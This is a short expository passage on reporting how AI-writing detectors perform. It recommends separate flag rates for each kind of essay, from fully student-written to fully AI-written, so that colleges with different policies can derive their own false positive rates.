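A separate flag rate for each kind of text is the most useful item to report, and testers often leave it out. A false positive rate and a recall fit only the label that the testers chose, and readers can't convert them to another label. With separate flag rates, a reader can work out the scores for any rule that doesn't split one of those kinds of text. A college could publish one sentence: "At this setting, the detector flagged 2% of 400 essays that students wrote alone, 30% of 250 that AI polished, 90% of 150 that AI wrote from a student's outline, 40% of 100 that students rewrote from an AI draft, and 98% of 100 that AI wrote and nobody read." A university that allows polishing and one that forbids it could each use that sentence to calculate a false positive rate, and their rates would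 differ.
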